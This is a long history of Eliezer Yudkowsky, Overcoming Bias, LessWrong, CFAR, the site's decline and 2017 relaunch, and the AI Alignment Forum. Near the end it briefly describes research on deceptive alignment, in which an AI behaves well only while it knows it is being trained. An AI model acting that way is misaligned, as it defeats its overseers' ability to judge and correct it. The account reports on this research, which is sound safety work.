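# Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Founding of LessWrong and the Rationalist Community

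## How LessWrong was founded, 2001 to 2009

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded it in early 2009, largely from essays he had already published on another blog, Overcoming Bias. People in the community around the site call themselves rationalists, meaning people who try to get better at forming true beliefs (epistemic rationality) and at acting to achieve their goals (instrumental rationality). This usage is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes. The site later became one of the main places where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

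Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979, dropped out of school in eighth grade and never attended high school or college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He is best known for the view that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity unless its makers had first worked out how to give it safe goals. He and Nate Soares argued for this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

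### Why an AI theorist began to teach reasoning

Yudkowsky's turn to teaching reasoning began on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about superintelligent AI, transhumanism (the project of improving human beings through technology) and threats to human survival. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000, while the LessWrong wiki's history of the site puts the list's creation "around 2001". According to the wiki, Yudkowsky repeatedly complained there that the others could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and went mostly quiet to work on AI safety himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required until a self-sustaining culture existed, and to keep looking for new researchers while he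 returned to the problem.

This explanation is the editors' reconstruction, not Yudkowsky's own statement, and it probably simplifies his motives, but it fits what he wrote. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he complained of people who wanted to build general-purpose AI without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out. "They look like automatic killers to me," he wrote. By his account, they replied that if he delayed, someone else would take the prize. If able people were reasoning this badly about a subject where one mistake might be fatal, explaining the subject to them again was unlikely to help, and he had to start with how to reason.

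### Overcoming Bias

He did so on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started in November 2006. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page confirms that Hanson was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford University in 2005. An early snapshot of the blog lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom and his FHI colleague Anders Sandberg, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it, with Hanson as chief editor.

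A blog post from the launch week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), includes Hanson's statement of purpose. He wrote that people tend towards overconfidence and wishful thinking and, worse, towards believing they have already corrected for both. He proposed putting a bit less effort into each particular topic and a bit more into the general topic of how to be less biased.

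Yudkowsky posted daily for long stretches, and each essay linked back to earlier ones that the reader was supposed to know. He wrote his larger arguments as series that could run for a month, which is why the essays as a whole are called the Sequences. In *Penguicon & Blook*, he wrote that he planned to finish the serial material by August 2008 and then turn it into a book, but he missed that deadline. In 2015, MIRI published more than 300 of the posts as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

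### What the Sequences teach

The essays start from cognitive biases, the systematic errors that human minds make. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had spent decades documenting them. Yudkowsky added the idea that avoiding bias is a skill. The opening essay, as summarized in one line on LessWrong's *Article summaries* page, compares rationality to a martial art of the mind, because everyone has the machinery but few train it. He also warned that learning a list of biases can make a person reason worse, because it is so easy to notice them only in opponents' arguments.

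A second idea is that a belief is a map, the world is the territory, and a map is good to the extent that it matches the territory. Uncertainty is therefore a feature of the map. A coin that has landed under a cup already shows heads or tails, and "50%" describes the uncertainty of someone who has not looked. "Probability is in the Mind", one of the sample essays that the editors listed on LessWrong's *About Less Wrong* page, makes this point. "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", also listed there, judges a belief by what it leads its holder to expect to see, so a belief that fits whatever happens is useless as a map.

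Probability then measures how strongly a person should believe something, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for how much new evidence should change that belief. Yudkowsky's standard illustration comes from *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, an essay he wrote before the blog existed. In a group of women who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. Mammograms come back positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

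The tempting answer is somewhere near 80%. Counting heads shows why that is wrong. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but 9.6% of them, about 950, test positive as well. That makes about 1,030 positive tests, of which 80 belong to women who are ill, and 80 divided by 1,030 is about 7.8%. As a formula:

P(ill | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.10304 ≈ 0.078

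The test is still informative. A positive result is about 8.3 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it (80% against 9.6%), and it raises her chance of having cancer from 1% to almost 8%. Someone who answers 80% has confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, and has ignored the initial 1%.

The same numbers illustrate "Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence", another of the sample essays. Of the 10,000 women, 20 have cancer and test negative, while about 8,950 are healthy and test negative, so a negative result lowers the chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.2%. A negative result must count against any hypothesis that a positive result would support. The average of the chance after a positive result (7.8%) and after a negative one (0.2%), weighted by how often each result occurs, is the original 1%, so nobody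 can honestly plan to be more convinced after a test than before it.

In the mammogram example, the three starting figures come from counting patients. For a question like whether AI will destroy humanity, there are no past cases to count, so a person has to estimate the figures by judgment. The theorem only keeps those estimates consistent with one another, which is useful, but less so than the example may suggest.

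### From plan to launch

By November 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to stop posting daily. Hanson also intended to post less once the two had finished a long-planned debate, carried out over many posts in late 2008, about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very fast. On 17 November, in *Whither OB*, Yudkowsky asked readers what should happen to the blog. He and Hanson could find enough good authors to keep up a post a day, perhaps seven people writing weekly. They could open a community site where anyone could post, readers would vote, and editors would move the best pieces to a front page. Or they could close the blog and leave the archive online.

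Yudkowsky favoured keeping Overcoming Bias at a slower pace and opening a community site beside it. The blog had more than a quarter of a million page views a month, and its most popular post was by a reader, Kai Chang, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. "It feels premature," Yudkowsky wrote, "but I would like to try to launch an online rationalist community." The comments were mixed. Many readers said they could hardly keep up with the existing posts and would be happy with one a week. One predicted that user-written content would make the site like Digg, a link-sharing site with a poor reputation for discussion. Another expected the site to attract people who thought they were rational and didn't want to improve. Somebody mentioned that Reddit had opened its source code and suggested that customising it might be a place to start.

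The domain lesswrong.com was registered on 10 December. In January 2009 an Australian software firm, Tricycle Developments (later Trike Apps), assigned a newly hired developer to turn Reddit's code into a blogging platform with votes and karma, the points users gain or lose from other people's votes. On 27 January Yudkowsky told readers to expect a more open sister site, tentatively called "Less Wrong", where all posts would first appear. The chief editors would promote the best of them to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the new site's front page. He added that he, Hanson and "Nick" might separate the two sites again if readers failed to send in good posts.

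They separated LessWrong and Overcoming Bias almost at once. Yudkowsky announced the LessWrong beta in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story* and wrote that "Robin, Nick, and myself" had revised some of the plans, but he did not explain which or why. (Nick is almost certainly Bostrom.) LessWrong got its own front page and promoted posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, though it had co-bloggers for a time in 2012 and 2013.

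The beta opened without Yudkowsky's old posts, which LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]* calls the site's "seed material". They were imported later. At first only administrators could post, while everyone else tested registration and comments. In *My First New Site is Live* (2009), the Trike developer mentioned a "questionably named user posting off topic content" and a bug report thread that had filled up immediately. On 5 March, Yudkowsky announced in *Posting now enabled* (2009) that anyone with 20 karma could publish.

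This drawn-out opening explains why writers disagree about the site's birthday:

- **1 February 2009** appears in some reference works and matches no known event. The software was still unfinished in late January and the beta was weeks away. Most likely somebody turned a bare "February 2009" into a full date.
- **26 February 2009** is the day the beta went live. It was a Thursday, the weekday the developer gives. On GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the site, the bug thread carries that date; the announcement on Overcoming Bias is stamped 4:06 the next morning in universal time, which was still the evening of the 26th in California.
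- **5 March 2009** is the day ordinary users could begin to post. Scott Alexander, soon one of the site's most popular writers, settled on roughly this date in *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), after first remembering 11 March. Contributors to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cite him for "early March".

The site as software dates from 26 February, but 5 March is a better founding date for the community blog that Yudkowsky had proposed in November, because until then only the people running it could write posts.

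### The first rules

The karma threshold meant that newcomers had to earn points by commenting before they could write a post. According to the surviving About page of the original LessWrong, a vote on a comment was worth one point and a vote on a main-page post was worth ten. Comments appeared collapsed to most readers once their score fell to −3. Users could cast downvotes up to four times their own karma, so someone who had never contributed could not downvote. Editors chose which posts to promote to the front page, based on popularity, new content, clear argument, good writing and importance.

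It is unclear how much of this applied in March 2009. The About post is dated 23 February 2009, but one version describes the site's wiki, which did not exist until 12 March, and it opens with a note about the site's replacement in 2018. The 20-point threshold certainly applied, because Yudkowsky stated it at the time, but the rest may have been added over the following years. Voting had side effects from the start. On the day posting opened, the user Kaj Sotala remarked that he had felt driven to upvote a comment because its score was already high.

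The surviving text also omits an early rule against discussing AI, but the rule did exist. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* page, Yudkowsky asked users to wait until the end of April 2009 before discussing artificial general intelligence or the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. The stated reason was to keep the new blog on topic, a fair worry just after the long debate with Hanson. Users mostly complied, and joked about the ban. They called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named", and one asked whether the ban covered thought experiments about a superhuman predictor.

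The ban on discussing AI lasted about nine weeks. It is weak evidence against the suspicion that the talk of rationality was only a way to interest people in AI, since a founder who meant to bring the subject back would also be likely to make the ban temporary.

### What the Future of Humanity Institute contributed

The evidence suggests that FHI played a smaller role in LessWrong than the site's About page implied. For years the page said LessWrong was "brought to you by" FHI, which suggests a paying sponsor, followed by a disclaimer that neither FHI nor Oxford University necessarily endorsed any view on the site.

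FHI lent its name to LessWrong, as it had to Overcoming Bias. In October 2008 a reader who blogged as nameandnature (2008) described Overcoming Bias as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Whither OB* Yudkowsky wrote that FHI and the Singularity Institute had both volunteered funding for software "if necessary". No record of a payment by FHI has come to light, and the free Reddit code made the offer less necessary. Overcoming Bias' *About* page listed several organisations as "supporting" the blog but said that none had paid the bloggers to write. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that FHI was short of funds in those years and had three salaried researchers besides the director. He counts Overcoming Bias among the institute's outreach and calls it a seed for LessWrong.

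Bostrom seems to have joined the discussions that revised the plan. Hanson did more. He had founded and edited the blog where Yudkowsky built his readership, and he served as an administrator of the new site and published a post there on 1 March. But he was employed by George Mason University, so his work counts as FHI staff time only through his affiliation with FHI.

Trike Apps adapted the code, hosted the site and maintained it for years. In a later post, the user Maxwell thanked the firm for "creating & maintaining Less Wrong" and conceded that users mostly mentioned it when something broke. The developer's account of the launch leaves out who, if anyone, paid for the work. By about 2017, LessWrong's *Administration* page listed MIRI as the source of financial support and Trike as the host. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring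 and fundraising in 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

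## Growth, offshoots and decline, 2009 to 2017

In March and April 2009, shortly after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky wrote *The Craft and the Community*, a series of essays on how people could get better at reasoning together. He had written the Sequences mostly for a reader working alone, but here he discussed what a school of rationality would need. Parts of the series read like a plan for what other people built over the next few years.

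Yudkowsky pointed out that someone with a first-degree black belt has had more systematic training in hitting people than rationalists get in thinking. He also used martial arts as a warning. Students at a school who never fight outsiders can't find out that their techniques fail, so they defer to teachers and tradition. He thought psychotherapy had split into rival schools for a similar reason: nobody could measure who got better results, so therapists won prestige by founding a school and attracting students. He therefore wanted ways to test rationality training. A school might prove itself on a real problem, such as running a hedge fund. Researchers might find a measure that works on each of a hundred students. An organisation deciding whom to trust would need a test that people couldn't easily game.

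In other essays, Yudkowsky explained why people like his readers cooperate badly. They speak up when they disagree and keep quiet when they agree, so anyone who proposes a joint project hears only objections. They also demand too much before joining a group. He compared them to 50 people dividing a sum of money and each insisting on 20%, which would take ten times the sum. He suggested learning from churches, which bring people together every week, and organising rationalist groups around good causes instead of worship.

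In one essay, Yudkowsky also confirmed the motive that the LessWrong wiki's editors ascribe to him. He wrote that after years of getting bogged down in his own work, he "threw up [his] hands" and set about creating rationalists. He asked each cause that created rationalists not to try to keep them all. He ended the series by saying that he had mainly developed epistemic rationality and was leaving the rest, including teaching, testing, group coordination and fighting procrastination, to others.

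### From readers to a community

Readers began to meet in person, and groups in New York and Berkeley became the best established. LessWrong advertised meetups on its front page, though many groups later moved to their own mailing lists. By late 2015 the meetup map showed so few events that a user in Austin, Texas, found Brussels among the five nearest to him.

Yudkowsky's most effective recruiting tool was his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in free instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. Harry's adoptive father, an Oxford professor, brings him up on science, and at the school of magic Harry forms hypotheses about how spells work and tests them. In LessWrong's 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, about a quarter had found the site through the story. It also brought in donors. *Timeline of the rationality community* quotes a review in which MIRI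 asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute, and four named the story.

Other writers also drew a large audience. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* ranks the site's posts by page views. Luke Muehlhauser, who went on to run MIRI, wrote three of the posts near the top: "How to Be Happy" (551,000 views), "How to Beat Procrastination" (378,000) and "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject" (266,000). The only post above them, "Don't Get Offended", seems to rank first because people typed that phrase into Google. Yudkowsky's essays fill much of the rest of the list.

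LessWrong also introduced people to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to Longterm Wiki, 31% of respondents to a 2014 survey of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 that share had fallen to 8.2%.

### Habits of the community

Outsiders first notice that rationalists state beliefs as probabilities. A rationalist may say "70%" where someone else would say "probably". They can then check their accuracy, since about seven in ten of the statements a person rates at 70% should turn out true. The habit comes from Yudkowsky's essays on Bayes' theorem. Users recorded such forecasts on a public site called PredictionBook, including one on whether LessWrong would get more page views in 2017 than in 2016.

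Betting puts money behind stated probabilities. Someone who believes something is 90% likely should be willing to risk up to $9 to win $1 on it, and people who won't take that bet often discover that they didn't mean 90%. The habit of betting on beliefs owes at least as much to Hanson, who had promoted betting markets to settle factual disputes since long before the blog.

Most of the community's shared vocabulary reached it through Yudkowsky. To "update" is to change a belief in response to evidence. "Politics is the mind-killer", the title of one of his essays, became the standard objection to partisan argument on the site. He borrowed other terms, such as "map and territory", and users added their own, such as "ugh field", the aversion that builds up around an unpleasant task until a person avoids even thinking about it. The jargon saves time among people who have read the same essays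 but makes their conversations harder for others to follow.

Yudkowsky had less to do with the community's group houses and rituals. Many rationalists moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they shared houses partly because of the rents and partly for the company. In 2011 Raymond Arnold, a member of the New York group, started a secular winter solstice celebration with songs and speeches. Petrov Day, however, came from a Yudkowsky post. It marks 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that rationalists should build communities offline, but other people shaped and organised them.

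### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that grew out of MIRI, tried to build the school that Yudkowsky had called for. Organisers held a first "minicamp" on rationality in summer 2011 and filed the paperwork for a nonprofit that July. Most accounts date CFAR to 2012 because the group had no settled name until MIRI announced one that May. They list Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders.

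Yudkowsky is not usually listed among CFAR's founders, but the organisation depended on him. His 2009 series had made the case for such a school, and his essays and the Harry Potter story supplied material for its classes. He also used the story to ask readers for donations to CFAR. The founders and their staff turned essays into exercises and ran the organisation. They also recruited the academic psychologists Paul Slovic and Keith Stanovich as advisers.

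A standard workshop lasted about four days, with a few dozen participants staying together at one venue. In the mid-2010s it cost around $3,900 per person. Instructors taught techniques in short classes, participants practised them in pairs on problems from their own lives, and in the evenings people talked.

A *trigger-action plan* is for things a person means to do and keeps forgetting. It adapts what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls implementation intentions:

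1. Choose a small goal, such as stretching every morning.
2. Find a trigger, some specific event that already happens at the right moment. "In the morning" is too vague, but "when I switch the kettle on" works.
3. Choose an action small enough to start at once, such as one stretch against the kitchen counter.
4. Picture the trigger and then the action several times over, until one brings the other to mind.
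5. Try it for a few days, and if it fails, change the trigger or shrink the action.

*Double crux* is for two people who disagree. Suppose Ana wants the city to close a shopping street to cars and Ben does not.

1. They state the disagreement precisely: which street, and closed at what hours.
2. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the street if it turned out to be false. Ana supports the closure because she expects the shops to keep their customers, and would drop the idea if they didn't. Ben opposes it because he expects the shops to lose them, and would accept it if they didn't.
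3. They have found a double crux, since both positions depend on what happens to the shops.
4. They stop arguing about the street and look up what happened to shops in places that tried this.

If the two people's cruxes don't match, they keep looking, and sometimes find that they disagree about values, which sales figures can't settle. The method also works only if both people say honestly what would change their minds, and people willing to do that probably argued fairly well before they learned it.

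CFAR tested its workshops in a small randomised trial with 50 participants. According to surveys of the participants and people close to them, those who attended a workshop became less neurotic, meaning less prone to worry and low mood, and gained self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what one sets out to do.

Fifty people is very few. If CFAR split them evenly, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, was about

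1.96 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.55

either way, so the trial could reliably detect only large effects. Participants also knew whether they had attended, and so, presumably, did their friends and families. In 2015 CFAR published a follow-up study that compared alumni's answers before a workshop with their answers about a year later, but it had no control group, so it could not separate the workshop's effect from whatever else had changed in a year. Feeling calmer and more capable is worth something, but it is not evidence of more accurate beliefs. By the standard Yudkowsky set in 2009, CFAR never showed that it could teach rationality. Jennifer Kahn, who wrote about a workshop for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016, found that some of the techniques helped her change her own habits, though she disliked the jargon and the groupthink.

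In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism, gave CFAR $304,000 for its summer programme, SPARC. In July it gave CFAR another $1,035,000 over two years. In December Salamon announced that CFAR would concentrate on improving the thinking of people who work to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Yudkowsky had started writing about rationality because of that risk, so the change returned CFAR to his original purpose, though it also moved CFAR further from the general craft he had described in 2009.

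CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, then paused them as the pandemic began. It started offering a revised programme in 2025. Salamon was its president as of September 2026.

### Why the site declined

While these offshoots grew, LessWrong shrank. The site's own history page puts its peak at "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which is much too low. Rice, in *LessWrong analytics post*, published the count for every day from 26 February 2009 to 3 January 2017, and the average over the whole period is about 18,000. The best month, April 2012, averaged 32,400, and the worst since the early days, June 2016, averaged 9,450. Comparing the same month each year removes seasonal swings:

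| April | Average page views a day | Change in a year | Events since the previous April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8,800 | | Site opens; the Sequences end |
| 2010 | 11,700 | +32% | Harry Potter story begins |
| 2011 | 24,800 | +112% | |
| 2012 | 32,400 | +31% | First minicamp; CFAR files its paperwork |
| 2013 | 26,500 | −18% | CFAR workshops; Slate Star Codex begins |
| 2014 | 19,400 | −27% | |
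| 2015 | 18,700 | −3% | First ban for vote abuse; Harry Potter story ends |
| 2016 | 12,100 | −35% | Second ban for vote abuse |

Writing on the site declined before page views, which include visits by people who arrive from a search engine and never return. *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, a 2014 post based on another user's data, found that the number of posts with positive karma and the total karma users awarded each month had both been falling since 2011. The post's tentative explanation was a drop in visitors. But traffic kept rising until spring 2012, so writers seem to have started leaving before readers did.

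Yudkowsky's withdrawal does not by itself fit the timing of the decline well. Traffic more than tripled in the three years after he ended the Sequences in April 2009. EA Forum says that he switched his main focus to fiction around 2013, but by then he had been publishing the Harry Potter story for three years, and it was sending readers to the site. According to LessWrong's history, the change around 2013 was that MIRI had enough supporters for him to work on AI research instead of building a community. In *LessWrong 2.0*, a post from late 2015, Matthew Graves called the site a booster rocket that had lifted MIRI to where it needed to be and could now fall away. The site could do without Yudkowsky's daily posts as long as other people were writing good ones.

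The most popular of those other writers was Scott Alexander, who started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, on 13 February 2013. LessWrong's traffic was already 11% below its peak that January, and the decline then sped up. Between April 2013 and April 2014, the site lost more than a quarter of its page views. Alexander's departure probably made the decline a good deal worse. On his own blog he could write about politics, which LessWrong's users discouraged, and Graves suspected that journalists felt safer linking to one man's blog than to LessWrong.

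The move offline fits the turning point best, since CFAR held its minicamps between May and July 2012, just after traffic peaked. The few dozen participants could not by themselves account for thousands of missing page views, but they included many of the people who wrote the posts. According to a commenter on the 2014 post, people became friends at workshops, moved to the Bay Area, lived together or started companies, and carried on their conversations on Facebook and private mailing lists. Another user, replying to Graves, said she rarely posted any more because she could wait for her roommates to come downstairs if she wanted to discuss an idea with rationalists. Snobbery may also have played a part. A commenter on *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* suspected that spending time on the site slightly lowered the status of people at MIRI, because it marked them as followers.

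These three explanations overlap almost entirely. Between 2011 and 2013 the site lost most of its best writers to MIRI, CFAR, new companies and personal blogs, and nobody as good replaced them. Graves added that by 2012 the writers had perhaps said most of what they had to say about rationality, and newcomers could not tell whether other subjects were welcome.

The vote abuse came too late to have caused the first fall. Users began discussing it openly in June 2014. Someone was downvoting everything that certain members had written, whatever its quality, and on 3 July a moderator banned a user called Eugine_Nier for it. He apparently came back under another name. Moderators banned a second account for retaliatory downvoting in December 2015, and a year later the site disabled downvotes. Traffic in December 2014 was within about 1% of the previous December, which suggests that the abuse had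 not driven readers away in large numbers. But page views don't measure how many people decided not to write, and one regular recalled that the downvoting had soured every political debate. The abuse may well have kept former writers from coming back.

The site's design had similar effects. *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex* points out that Reddit buries a downvoted post, while LessWrong left it visible on the Discussion page. Dividing the site into Main, Discussion and open threads also invited complaints that posts were in the wrong place. But LessWrong had grown quickly on much the same software.

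The lack of anyone with a mandate to fix the site also doesn't explain why the decline began. The owners kept LessWrong running without developing it, and *A Brief History of LessWrong*, by the team that later took over, says that the site had only volunteer hours before 2017, but this was equally true during the good years. Neglect only explains why the decline lasted so long. When Graves asked in 2015, both MIRI and Trike Apps were willing to make changes and pay for them. Yudkowsky had warned in 2009 that online communities die when they won't defend themselves, but he relied on users' votes for that defense, and the abuse turned those votes into the problem.

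The events of late 2016 also suggest that people mattered more than software. At the end of November, Salamon publicly urged the scattered writers to return to a single shared conversation. Page views rose from about 9,500 a day in October to 12,400 in December, although the site still ran on its old code.

LessWrong's steepest drop came between April 2015 and April 2016. The most likely cause is the end of the Harry Potter story in March 2015, though the timing is the only evidence for this. The story had been one of the site's main sources of new readers, and its last chapters lifted traffic to about 23,000 page views a day that month. None of the usual explanations accounts for the drop, since the best-known writers had already been gone for two years. Retaliatory downvoting in 2015 may also have contributed. By December 2015 Graves was leaning towards closing LessWrong to new posts and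 keeping it as an archive.

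## Revival and the Alignment Forum, 2017 to 2026

Despite his doubts, Graves thought he probably cared more than anyone else about keeping LessWrong alive, so he took on fixing it. He made slow progress. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) he admitted that he had lacked some of the core skills and had never quite had the time to make the site his top priority.

Salamon gave the project a purpose in her November 2016 appeal, which argued that people working together on a hard problem need a single place to discuss it. When writers scatter across blogs and Facebook, nobody can assume others have read an argument, so people repeat it instead of refuting it or building on it. In the comments, users complained that they didn't know who owned the site or whether Yudkowsky still had a veto. Several wanted one person with full authority, and they settled on Graves, who was already a moderator.

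Oliver Habryka, a programmer, joined Graves in early 2017 and did most of the work. He had put it off for months because he expected Arbital, a website Yudkowsky had helped design for explaining difficult subjects, to solve the same problems. Ben Pace ran the project with him, and Raymond Arnold, who had started the solstice celebration, worked on it part-time. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, a volunteer who had helped with the software, gave $10,000. CFAR legally owned the project and did its accounts.

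The open beta began on 20 September 2017 at a temporary address. Graves had promised that users with 1,000 or more karma would decide whether it replaced the old site. In *Leaving beta: Voting on moving to LessWrong.com* (2018), he explained that the alternative was a static archive of the old essays. According to *LW Migration Announcement* (2018), 102 of the 376 eligible users voted to move and 15 voted for the archive, which was 87% in favour on a turnout of 31%. The new site took over on 22 March 2018.

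Nobody could vote to keep the old site running, because Trike Apps was struggling to patch its code and wanted to stop maintaining it. The vote is therefore good evidence that few veterans wanted an archive, but weak evidence that they liked the new design. One regular still preferred the old site but saw no point in keeping it, because it was dead.

### Yudkowsky's part in the relaunch

Yudkowsky was not on the team, but he was one of the people whose agreement it needed. In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), Habryka, Pace and Graves wrote that they still broadly agreed with the principles he had set and that *The Craft and the Community* strongly influenced them. They continued to discourage political argument, as he had. They also quoted his own criticism of the Sequences, that he had taught the theory without realising that the hard part was learning to practise it.

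From late October 2017 he also posted the chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria* on the beta, where they were the most prominent early reading. MIRI published them as a book that November. The book is about when a person may reasonably trust their own judgment over that of experts and institutions. An outsider can't expect to value a share more accurately than the stock market does, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. Other institutions give nobody that incentive. Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, which he believed had created too little money for years. The officials who set its policy faced no penalty for being wrong, and an outsider who saw the mistake had no way to profit from fixing it.

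So Yudkowsky advised readers to look at an institution's incentives before deferring to it. People who already overrate themselves may then find bad incentives in any institution they disagree with. His answer was to bet and experiment often, and to admit mistakes quickly.

### Three bottlenecks

Habryka published his analysis of the old site's problems shortly before the beta opened. Once someone had the authority and money to fix the site, he saw three bottlenecks.

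The biggest problem was that the community could not build on its past ideas. People had excellent discussions on Facebook and forgot them within a week. Habryka compared this to physics with no journals and a single textbook about a decade old, with the Sequences as the textbook. He wanted a canon that users could add to and correct. The new site presented the Sequences and a selection of Scott Alexander's essays as books to read in order, and it let users arrange posts into their own sequences. In December 2019 the team added an annual review, in which users vote on which older posts have held up. The team printed the winners of the first review as a set of books.

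The second bottleneck was separating good posts from the rest. Habryka expected newcomers to write naive posts, as undergraduates do, and thought they had to in order to learn, but he wanted to spare everyone else from reading them. Under his plan, a new post appeared only on its author's page until a moderator, or an author with enough karma, moved it to the front page. The front page ranked posts by karma and age, and moderators picked about three a week to feature.

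The third was moderation. On the old site, moderators could delete comments and ban accounts, but could not undo a banned user's votes or easily find that person's other accounts. Habryka and Arnold built tools to cancel someone's past and future votes, see who had voted on a post, and check the IP address behind an account. The team also planned to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts, hoping this would appeal to writers like Alexander, who preferred the independence of a personal blog.

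### How much a vote counts

Habryka also gave experienced users more voting power, on the grounds that people who regularly have good ideas are better at noticing other people's. In the first version, a vote counted for the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma:

weight = log₅(karma)

A vote from a user with 25 karma was worth 2 points, since 5² = 25. With 125 karma it was worth 3, with 625 it was worth 4, and with 3,125 it was worth 5. Each extra point took five times as much karma, so a veteran with 25 times a newer user's karma might outvote them by only 5 to 3. The rule also made fake accounts less useful, since it would take five accounts with 5 karma each to cancel out the vote of one user with 3,125.

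Habryka experimented with a more ambitious system modelled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. Votes from trusted users would count for more, and a user would become trusted by receiving such votes. This definition of trust is circular, but the scores can be computed with linear algebra. The site never adopted the system.

In 2018 the team replaced the logarithm with fixed steps and two kinds of vote. The EA Forum adopted the system, and *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* lists the steps. A normal vote is worth 1 point, rising to 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma and 3 at 25,000. Users can hold down the button to cast a strong vote, which is worth up to 16 points at 500,000 karma.

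A normal vote from a user with 625 karma fell from 4 points to 1, and one from a user with 3,125 karma fell from 5 to 2. Normal votes became more equal, but strong votes still differed widely in weight, and the system relied on users not to overuse them. Supporters of weighting say it stops a crowd of new visitors from deciding the score when a post becomes popular. In an early version, authors automatically cast a strong vote for their own comments. One user objected that a typical score then reflected who had written a comment more than what anyone else thought of it. Some users also complained that the new site served insiders.

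### The Alignment Forum

The same team built the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. It replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015 and specialised in mathematical theory. Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the older forum was difficult to maintain, made it hard to bring in new researchers, and covered only one of several approaches. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October.

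Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. It started with between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at organisations in the field and their collaborators. Everything members post there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Members can promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Forum. According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the system recommends people to the moderators as possible members if their work is promoted often and earns enough karma from existing members. Some LessWrong users have called the bar far too high and argued that LessWrong itself is the real alignment forum. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) reports that several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by then.

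Several influential pieces of research appeared there before their authors released them as papers:

- **Deceptive alignment.** In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors posted *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a series about AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. Such a system might behave well only because it understands that it is being trained, and stop when it no longer has a reason to.
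- **Embedded agency.** In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theory treats the agent as a player outside the game, but a real AI runs on hardware that it can damage or alter.
- **Activation steering.** In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues showed that they could change what a language model wrote by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state as it ran, without retraining it. The basic idea was not new: Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters had steered a model in a similar way in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022).

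Habryka credits the Forum with making the field much easier to learn. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit he runs, said in a late 2025 appeal for donations that understanding alignment from public material took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. The appeal quotes Rohin Shah, later a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Shah was well placed to judge, but he had written one of the Forum's opening series. Nobody seems to have measured the hours, and other guides also appeared in those years.

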